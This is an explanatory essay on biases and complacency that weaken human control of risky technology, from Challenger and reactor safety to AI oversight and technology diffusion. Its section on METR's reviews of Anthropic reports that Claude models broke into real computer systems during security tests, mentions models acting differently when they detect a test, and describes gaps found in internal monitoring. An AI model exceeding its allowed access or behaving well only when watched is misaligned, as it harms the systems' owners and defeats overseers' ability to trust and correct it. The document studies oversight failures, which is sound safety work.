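*The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) points out a flaw in experiments on games of chance. People with no control cannot underestimate how much they have, so any errors must be overestimates. *Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) had already addressed this flaw by also studying people who had a great deal of control.

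Collins describes a task Gino and colleagues used, in which people clicked a mouse to try to change the colour of a screen. When clicking worked 0 or 15 per cent of the time, people thought they had more control than they did. When it worked 85 per cent of the time, they thought they had less. They were accurate when it always worked. Gino and colleagues concluded that people simply estimate their control imperfectly, and that earlier researchers had seen a general bias because they studied situations in which people had little control.

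Moore and Healy's explanation of the quiz results works in much the same way. Suppose people start from a guess of 50 per cent and give 30 per cent of the weight to that guess and 70 per cent to what they observe. If clicking works 15 per cent of the time, they estimate 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 15 = 25.5 per cent. If it works 85 per cent of the time, they estimate 74.5 per cent. This simple version wrongly predicts an estimate of 85 per cent when clicking always works, perhaps because people then stop relying on their first guess.

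Other researchers have questioned the data in some of Gino's other papers, so it matters where these data came from. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report on their joint work, Moore says that Gino handled all the data files for this paper and that he never had the raw data. He also says that a direct replication of the second of its three studies, with a plan registered in advance and public data, largely reproduced the original results. The replication makes the finding considerably more credible, but it covers only one of the studies, and one of the original authors helped run it.

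If the finding is right, we should expect people to overestimate their control over what they build mainly when they have little control. Operators of a mature, reliable machine may underestimate their control and add precautions they don't need. Builders of a new machine that often surprises them are more likely to overestimate their control, which is the dangerous mistake. But a critic who wants to apply this to a particular technology first needs engineering evidence that its builders have little control over it.

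Even a useless control can reassure people. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide. Those who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas felt less anxious and had fewer symptoms, although the dial did nothing. The false reassurance helped these patients, but it could be dangerous in a control room.

### Predicting whether an AI will succeed

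People who supervise an AI system need to predict when it will fail to know when to step in. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people can do this, using 119 students in Zurich and a video game called lunar lander, in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. The students first played 30 rounds and landed successfully about one time in ten. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of 40 recorded landing attempts, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human, and guessed how each would end. The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often.

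| Students knew who was flying | Actual outcome | Correct guesses for the AI | Correct guesses for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Success | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Yes | Failure | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| No | Success | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| No | Failure | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The students were worse at predicting the AI even when they didn't know which pilot they were watching, so the difference probably came from how the AI flew. Human players usually steadied the ship above the landing pad and then came down. The AI tended to fly outside the flags and slide in along the ground. Six in ten of the recorded landings succeeded, so a student who always guessed "success" would have been right 60 per cent of the time. The students' predictions about the AI were right about 59 per cent of the time.

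On average, they thought they had predicted the AI and the human equally well, although the AI was harder to predict. But they did not overrate their ability to predict the AI. Their estimates of their own accuracy were close to the truth for the AI and slightly too low for the human.

The better players were an exception. Students whose landing rate was 10 percentage points higher rated their own accuracy about two points higher, but they were not actually more accurate. This may be the most relevant result for AI developers, who are often good at the tasks they give their systems.

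Predicting is only one part of control, and the students had no chance to intervene. They also received no feedback on their guesses and spent only about an hour on the experiment, while developers may study a system for months. But the students faced a much easier question than most developers do, since a landing could end in only two ways.

### Ranges that are too narrow

People can judge their control correctly on average and still be too sure of their estimate, an error Moore and Healy call overprecision. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range they are 90 per cent sure contains a number such as the length of the Nile. If people judge their uncertainty well, about nine in ten of their ranges will contain the right answer.

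People's ranges usually contain the truth far less often than they expect. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025), a review in *AI and Ethics*, gives the example of ranges that people were 98 per cent sure of but that contained the truth only about 68 per cent of the time. These people were wrong about 16 times as often as they expected. If their errors followed a bell curve, the spread was about 2.3 times as wide as they thought. With the same misjudgement, their 90 per cent ranges would contain the truth only about 52 per cent of the time.

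The consequences are worse for rare events. Suppose engineers build a sea wall high enough that they expect the year's highest water to top it only once in 1,000 years. If the yearly peaks follow a bell curve, and the engineers forecast the average peak correctly but underestimate the spread by the same factor of 2.3, water will top the wall about once in 11 years.

Overprecision also leads people to leave too small a margin for error. Albert Mannes and Don Moore asked people to estimate the local temperature on random days and rewarded accurate answers with lottery tickets. In some rounds, guesses that were too high also earned tickets, so anyone unsure of the answer should have guessed well above their best estimate. Participants guessed higher, but not by enough given how little they knew. They guessed high enough only when the researchers exaggerated participants' past errors by a factor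 of 2.5. Davies and Roy-Stang report that training with feedback also reduces overprecision, though people remain far from accurate.

### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear power offers a rare chance to compare engineers' estimates of how often a disaster would happen with how often it did. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. No large commercial plant had yet had a meltdown, so the team listed the ways in which equipment and operators could fail and combined the probabilities. They concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

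By 2026 the world's power reactors had run for about 21,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one meltdown. Five large reactors have melted down, in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The comparison depends on how one counts them. The last column gives the chance of at least that many events if the estimate were right and the events were independent.

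| What is counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Ratio to the estimate | Chance if the estimate were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores | 5 | 1 in 4,200 | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| Accidents | 3 | 1 in 7,000 | 2.9 | 9% |
| Accidents except Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,500 | 1.9 | 28% |

Defenders of nuclear power object to the first row because the three Fukushima meltdowns were not independent. A single tsunami knocked out the power that all three reactors needed for cooling. They also object to counting Chernobyl, a Soviet design that could become unstable at low power and lacked a Western-style containment building. The *Reactor Safety Study* had examined two American reactors with designs quite different from Chernobyl's. If both objections are accepted, there have been two accidents where the estimate implied one, and the difference could easily be bad luck. Counting smaller accidents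 in which fuel melted, such as those at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would make the record look worse.

The objection about linked failures is statistically fair, but it also points to a common weakness in risk estimates. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood has disabled both, the risk is about 11 in 10,000. An estimate that omits the flood is too low by a factor of about 11, even if every figure for the generators is correct.

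The industry also replies that these were old designs. Manufacturers of some newer reactors estimate less than one meltdown in a million reactor-years. They may be right, but we cannot confirm it from experience soon, because 400 such reactors would take 2,500 years to accumulate a million reactor-years.

The 1975 study's clearest error was to overstate its precision. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis said it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that their margins of error were much too narrow. The accident at Three Mile Island followed in March 1979. Even so, reactors usually ran safely. If the risk of a meltdown is 1 in 4,200 a year, a reactor that runs for 60 years has about a 1.4 per cent chance of melting down. NASA managers' estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk were much less accurate than the reactor study's.

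### Biases that could mislead AI developers

Critch wrote his list of biases in 2018 for a long paper on AI and human survival, but removed it because a prospective co-author thought academic AI researchers would find the psychology too unfamiliar. He published it separately some years later. He worried that developers might deploy an AI that nobody could stop, either because they underestimated its power or because they wrongly thought it shared human aims. Without a proper science of measuring an AI's power or aims, they would have to rely on intuition.

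Davies and Roy-Stang cover many more biases and suggest remedies for most of them. The table lists Critch's five biases and two from the later review, with the kind of evidence for each.

| Bias | Main evidence | Possible error by people working with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Games of chance and similar tasks | Failing to notice that they cannot stop a system |
| Scope insensitivity, or reacting alike to small and huge harms | What people would pay for public goods | Misjudging the size of a catastrophe |
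| Escalation of commitment, or persisting with a failing plan | Studies of management, including software projects | Keeping a design that is hard to make safe |
| Mere-exposure effect, or liking what is familiar | 208 experiments from 1968 to 1987 | Trusting a system because they have worked on it |
| Optimism bias | People's estimates of their own risk of cancer, divorce or accidents | Thinking their own system is safer than others |
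| Restraint bias, or overrating one's self-control | Smokers exposed to temptation | Relying on AI more than they intended |
| Overprecision | Ranges for factual quantities | Planning for too few possible outcomes |

None of this evidence comes from experiments on AI developers. The closest is a study from 2000 by Keil and colleagues, cited by Critch, which found that software teams seem especially prone to persist with failing approaches. An AI company that has spent years on one design is in a similar position, so applying the finding to it takes fairly little extrapolation. Applying the research on scope insensitivity takes much more. In one experiment that Davies and Roy-Stang describe, people would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. A developer might also fail to feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a billion, but wouldn't necessarily underestimate the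 risk as a result. Critch says this bias could push estimates in either direction.

Critch tried to choose biases that had survived psychology's replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings could not be repeated. The experiments on choice have since weakened the case for the illusion of control. Optimism bias is open to Benoît and Dubra's objection about drivers, because most people can reasonably believe their risk is below average if a minority face most of the risk.

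Davies and Roy-Stang argue that developers who are racing to release products may have a stronger illusion of control, because research on financial trading suggests that the illusion grows under stress and competition. They propose a direct test in which people play a game with AI partners that follow instructions 100 per cent of the time, 90 per cent, 80 per cent and so on, and rate their control over each. If Gino and colleagues are right, people would overrate their control mainly over the partners that rarely obey, so the result would depend on how low a rate of obedience the experimenters included. Davies and Roy-Stang also mention the harder problem that an AI might cooperate only to gain people's trust. The experimenters would then record a high level of control and might be as mistaken as the participants.

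Unlike most of the people in these studies, developers test a model thousands of times and get constant feedback on its ordinary mistakes, which should correct many errors of judgement. But like Rasmussen's team, they get almost no feedback on rare disasters.

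## How a run without accidents lowers caution

AI developers are not alone in getting little feedback on rare disasters. Anyone who runs a dangerous but fairly reliable machine sees it work nearly every day, and after some uneventful years people tend to inspect it less and put up with more faults. Safety researchers call this fall in vigilance complacency. It threatens control in the sense of safe operation, even in an organisation full of capable people who follow the rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way this happens and named it the normalisation of deviance. It works as a loop:

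1. Part of the machine behaves in a way its designers did not expect.
2. No harm follows.
3. The people in charge study the fault and decide that they can accept it.
4. The fault now counts as normal, so only a worse one would cause alarm, and the safety margin has shrunk.
5. The next decision starts from this lower standard.

Each step toward less caution can look reasonable to the people taking it. NASA repeated a cycle of accident-free flights and declining caution for more than four years before it lost the Space Shuttle Challenger.

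### The O-rings

Morton Thiokol made the segments of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. Thiokol's engineers did not expect hot gas to damage the rings, but on the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned about a millimetre of rubber off one of them. Engineers then cut considerably more rubber from spare rings, found that the rings still sealed, and concluded that there was a margin of safety.

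Late in 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as a part without a dependable backup, because the second ring might not seal once pressure had bent the metal. A few months later it waived its own rule requiring a backup for such parts. In 1984 soot began to get past the first ring. After a cold launch in January 1985, engineers found blackened grease between the rings, and that April hot gas burned through a ring in a nozzle joint and began to erode its backup. NASA managers placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. In July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe.

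On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, Thiokol's engineers argued on a conference call against launching Challenger the next morning. They wanted the rings to be at least 12°C, their temperature at the coldest launch so far. NASA's booster managers objected that Thiokol had never set such a limit, and that gas had also got past a ring at 24°C. During a break that Thiokol requested, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then reversed the recommendation. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

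The engineers already had the data for a better case. They had compared mainly the flights with damaged rings, some cold and some warm, so temperature seemed to make little difference. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights. All four launched below 18°C had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had been irrelevant, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

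(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or about 1 in 250.

By leaving out the undamaged flights, the engineers had introduced a selection bias into their own warning.

### Rule-breaking or ordinary work

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules. She had expected to find that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. NASA required a formal review of every anomaly, and engineers at both organisations repeatedly signed statements that the joint was an acceptable risk. The warnings also arrived one at a time, mixed with flights that showed no damage, so few insiders saw the trend that is clear to an outsider reading the whole file after the accident.

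The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, was less forgiving. *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports him as saying that NASA had either deliberately misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense. But his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes much the same loop as Vaughan did. It recounts that before the last flight, officials noted that erosion had earlier reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, and called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the rings to a new bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

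Feynman found a similar decline in the rules for the main engines. By the usual aviation standard, engineers may run a part for only half as long as test samples have run without failing, and a crack counts as a failure. On one turbine, inspectors first found cracked blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The standard would have set the limit at about 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375. Some people then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

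The Shuttle's flight software was an exception. A separate group tested every change as a hostile customer would, and treated any error as serious. It had found only about six unexpected errors in the programme's history. Feynman saw no gradual lowering of standards there, so at least part of NASA was capable of vigilance.

Vaughan's account also has a selection problem. After an accident, investigators look for warnings that people had accepted, and in any complicated machine they will find some. People rarely write books about accepted faults that stayed harmless, so the Challenger case shows how normalisation can lead to disaster, but not how often it does. An organisation that flies spacecraft cannot stop work at every surprise. Feynman's test was whether anybody understood the cause. Nobody could explain why the rings eroded on some flights and not on others, so engineers could not use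 the damage seen so far to set a limit on what might happen next.

NASA later repeated the pattern with foam insulation. Foam broke off the Shuttle's fuel tank so often that managers came to treat it as a maintenance matter. In January 2003 a piece hit Columbia's wing, and the orbiter broke up on its return two weeks later, killing seven more people.

### The evidence from 24 safe flights

Managers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The engineers also disagreed about the chance of a main engine failure alone. Those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100.

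Before Challenger's last launch the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the risk on each flight is p and the flights are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)²⁴. To find the highest risk that the record could not rule out at the usual 95 per cent level, one sets this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

So 24 safe flights were compatible with a risk of nearly 12 per cent. Dividing three by the number of safe trials gives roughly the highest risk compatible with them. By this rule, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to show that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100,000.

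| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | Less than one in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 39% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 97% |
| 12 in 100 | 5% | Over 99.9% |

The figure of 1 in 25 comes from Louis Ullian, the safety officer at the launch range, who counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design and that special care could bring the failure rate somewhat below 1 in 100.

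The safe flights did almost nothing to show whether the managers' or the engineers' estimate was right. Someone who at first thought the two equally likely should have been only 56 per cent confident in the managers' estimate after 24 successes. The loss on the 25th flight then made the engineers' estimate hundreds of times more likely than the managers'. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Its analysts later put the risk on the earliest flights at around 1 in 10, which suggests that most of the engineers had been optimistic too.

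Near misses were more informative than the count of safe flights. Seven flights had come back with damaged joints between booster segments. Managers were reassured that all seven had survived, but by the same formula, seven survivals could not rule out a 35 per cent chance that a damaged joint would destroy the vehicle.

### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people generally read near misses this way. In one experiment, students, NASA staff and contractors judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated for lack of time. Each participant read one of three versions, which differed only in the ending. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, the flaw caused a fault, but a lucky alignment with the Sun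 saved the spacecraft. In the third, the alignment was unlucky and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had no trouble, and rated the one who lost the spacecraft lower.

Another experiment, by Dillon and Tinsley, asked people to steer a rover across Mars and decide whether to drive through a dust storm or stop and protect its wheels. Players who learned that the rover had already driven through storms undamaged were more likely to drive on. All the players had been told the odds of damage, and the near misses made that stated risk feel less dangerous rather than leading players to revise the odds. Driving on could have been sensible if players had revised them. If storms wrecked 40 per cent of rovers, for example, three undamaged trips in a row would happen only 22 per cent of the time, so a player might reasonably doubt the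 40 per cent.

Games and written scenarios leave out the penalties a real manager would face for losing a spacecraft. But they remove the main difficulty in studying accidents, because the experimenters decided at random who got lucky.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Social scientists have argued about whether organisations can still correct for such errors since Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after studying the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow sorted technologies by two properties. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee or immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that no single failure explains, however well it is managed. He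 called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they happen often.

Perrow also thought that the usual remedies conflict. Complex systems need operators who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central procedures. Adding a backup makes the system more complex and can create a new way to fail. Perrow recognised that the Challenger accident was a poor example of his theory, because one part failed in a way that engineers had warned about.

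Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to refute this pessimism: American air traffic control, a nuclear power station in California and the Navy's aircraft carriers. Carrier crews have an average age of around twenty and change constantly, yet they land jets at night on a short, moving deck. The Berkeley group attributed their success to continual training, overlapping checks and a readiness to let whoever sees a problem deal with it, whatever their rank. Any sailor on deck can stop a landing. Once, a seaman admitted to losing a tool that an engine might have sucked in. His superiors sent the airborne planes to land elsewhere, searched the deck, and afterwards commended him in front of the crew.

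The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley view, because the military had ample money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war, and no such war had occurred. He then searched the archives for close calls.

He found many. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch interceptors carrying nuclear weapons, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because someone was running a test tape when a satellite came over the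 horizon.

Some safety measures created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar in Thule, Greenland, partly so that the crew could check whether an attack had destroyed the radar if contact was lost. In 1968 the bomber crashed on the ice nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board, and the bombs' conventional explosives went off. A nuclear explosion there would have looked much like the attack the crew was meant to report. Sagan also found that commanders often hid mistakes or blamed individuals, so other units learned little from those mistakes.

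Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this record better. A defender of the Berkeley group can answer that the backups worked, because people caught every one of these errors in time. La Porte denied that the two theories were rivals, since his group had described how some organisations achieve long safe periods and had never claimed that these would last. Both theories are hard to refute, because Perrow can say of any safe system that its accident has not happened yet, and the Berkeley group chose organisations already known for their safety. The accident statistics are also too limited to show which theory is right. No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident with a nuclear yield in the 81 years since 1945, but by the formula used for the Shuttle, that is compatible with a risk of 3.6 per cent a year.

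### Commercial aviation

Airlines are the best evidence that people can operate a dangerous technology safely for a long time. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed on a commercial flight, by accident or attack, fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Perrow had classed aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled, so his theory does not predict such a decline. He attributed the industry's safety to its incentives, because crashes are public, passengers can go elsewhere, and powerful people also fly.

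Airlines also get far more feedback than NASA did. They make about 40 million flights a year, so a one-in-a-million fault will appear about 40 times a year. In the United States, an independent board investigates crashes. Pilots and controllers can also report their own mistakes in confidence, usually without penalty if the mistakes were honest. NASA has run this reporting system since 1976, ten years before the Challenger accident.

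Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley compared accidents and near misses at American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including other companies' accidents, and after near misses that had looked obviously dangerous, but not after near misses that had seemed harmless.

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators later found records of 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come close there, including 85 when they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration had the data but kept the helicopter route open. It had made a similar mistake after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. The agency estimated that about 15 more might crash over the life of the fleet without a fix, but it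 let the plane keep flying, and a second one crashed in March 2019.

### People who supervise automation

Complacency also affects individuals who monitor machines, and psychologists can measure it by making the machine fail. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simple simulator in which they steered, managed fuel and monitored an automatic system meant to detect engine faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, volunteers noticed about 33 per cent of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they noticed 82 per cent. Volunteers whose only task was to monitor the system caught most of the faults it missed, so divided attention was part of the cause. A later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that experts have the problem too and simple practice does not cure it.

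People can even do worse with an automatic aid than without one. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave some students in a flight simulation a computer that usually alerted them to important events. When it missed one, 59 per cent of these students responded correctly, compared with 97 per cent of students who had only the gauges. Both groups could see the same gauges.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found similar results in medicine when they had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

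People can therefore become less careful supervisors as a machine becomes more reliable. Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 100 tasks and an alert person catches 80 per cent of them, so that 2 in 1,000 tasks go wrong. Its developers then cut the error rate to 1 in 300, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only a third of the errors. About 2.2 tasks in 1,000 now go wrong, slightly more than before. Airport security services deal with this kind of inattention by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how much they miss.

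### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies now publish assessments of the risk from their own models, and some of the reasoning relies on past safety. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that experience with earlier models suggests the latest ones are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. NASA's reviewers also appealed to earlier flights, but Anthropic gives past experience as one of four grounds, which also include its alignment tests and its experience of deliberately training models to misbehave. The report's limitations section includes the main weakness of the argument, which is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

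In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. Its main doubt was that Anthropic's alignment tests might miss something, since some minor misbehaviour had already gone undetected.

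Weeks of use by millions of people are good evidence against frequent, visible misbehaviour. They are much weaker evidence against a rare failure, or against a model that behaves well while it is watched. Unlike an O-ring, which erodes in the same way whether or not anyone will inspect it, a model may act differently if it detects a test. A record of no incidents also means only that nobody has noticed any. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a contractor's error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth case, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and dated from January 2026, two months before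 METR's review. That case happened in testing, so the weeks of public use may still have been as uneventful as they seemed.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

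If METR is right, the safety margin came mostly from the models' limited abilities, and it will shrink as the models improve, even if nobody lowers a standard. A record of safe operation with weaker models would then be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe. In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, this time from AI that speeds up AI research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

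The October review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to get access similar to that of employees. The three reviewers had taken on their work earlier and did not have this access. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, and wants outsiders to know nearly as much about its systems as it does.

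Anthropic can also point to behaviour that does not fit the Challenger pattern. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed the first three break-ins and a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

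The company had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models. A critic could say it had learned to live with a known anomaly, though a careful company would also begin to fix a fault by describing it in public. Its first explanation to Congress was less candid. According to a critic's list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), a letter presented the break-ins as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. Amodei said he was proud of the overall record and named strict biological safeguards among the company's costly safety measures. Yet for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons had not been running on contractors'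 chats.

Outside testers can look for such gaps without waiting for an accident. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, and a similar exercise at OpenAI had the same result. The group that checked the Shuttle's software also tried to find faults before they caused an accident. Feynman reported that by the time of the Challenger accident, NASA managers were suggesting cuts to the group's tests because they thought such expensive checks were unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

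## Why restricted technologies spread anyway

An organisation can test its own machines as strictly as the Shuttle's software group did, but it has no say over anyone else's. A society that wants to keep a technology from being built, or to limit who has it, must influence rivals, smugglers and inventors it may never have heard of. Several pressures make this difficult.

### Pressures that spread a technology

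Those who break a restriction benefit when others obey it. Britain banned the export of much of its textile machinery until 1843. When William Gladstone asked the House of Commons to repeal the ban, he described an Italian who had wanted English machines for the Kingdom of Sardinia but ordered them from Belgium instead. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Gladstone blamed the ban for the growth of Belgian machine exports, which rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. The gains from breaking restrictions on AI would be much larger. *Explosive growth from AI automation* therefore predicts that rules on AI will work less like the regulation of nuclear energy and more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect.

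Restricted technologies also spread because different people discover them independently. Suppose 20 teams are working on an invention and each has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent, and shutting down one team lowers it only to 62 per cent. Independent discovery also undermines secrecy. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a form of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT reinvented Cocks's method a year later. American agencies can order an inventor not to disclose or even use an invention, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*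 (2025) notes, but they cannot give that order to someone abroad who has the same idea.

As a technology gets cheaper, a government has to watch more people to control it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites estimates that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition every 9 to 16 months, and that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years. If both trends continued for ten years, with methods improving at the slower rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $35,000. These trends may not last, but if they do, a rule that a government can now enforce on a few large companies would have to cover anyone with $35,000 to spend.

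A technology can also spread because people copy it. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) points out that people can copy information at almost no cost and send it with few traces, which makes export controls on it very hard to enforce. Machines and materials are harder to copy, and so are skills that exist mainly in people's heads.

Even a government that could overcome all this might act too late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol. Oil companies had been adding it since the 1920s, and by the time there was strong evidence that it harmed children, refineries and engines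 depended on it. Governments eventually got rid of it, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. Acting early is also risky, and *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* warns that a law based on vague forecasts may block something valuable. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can still change if they discover a mistake.

### Twenty actors and one decision

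Suppose 20 countries or companies could each build a dangerous machine. Each holds back with probability 0.95, and none of them influences the others. The chance that all 20 hold back is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If each of 20 members of a group has a 0.95 probability of holding back, and they decide independently, at least one will probably build the machine. For the whole group to hold back with probability 0.95, each member would need a probability of about 0.997. If each member's 0.95 applies to a single year, the chance that all 20 hold back for five years is below 1 per cent.

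The result depends heavily on the assumption that the choices are independent. Suppose the 20 sign a treaty that has a 90 per cent chance of holding. While it holds, each member complies with probability 0.995, and if it collapses, each holds back with probability 0.545. Each member's overall probability is still 0.95, but the chance that all of them hold back is now

0.9 × 0.995²⁰ + 0.1 × 0.545²⁰ ≈ 0.81.

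| How the 20 choices are related | Chance for each actor | Chance that all hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.95 | 36% |
| Linked by the treaty described above | 0.95 | 81% |
| Linked by a norm that all keep or all abandon | 0.95 | 95% |
| Dependent on one supplier, which refuses everyone with probability 0.95 | 0.9975 | 97% |

In the last row, the actors choose independently if the supplier sells. The supplier's refusal adds a second barrier, which also raises each actor's own chance of holding back.

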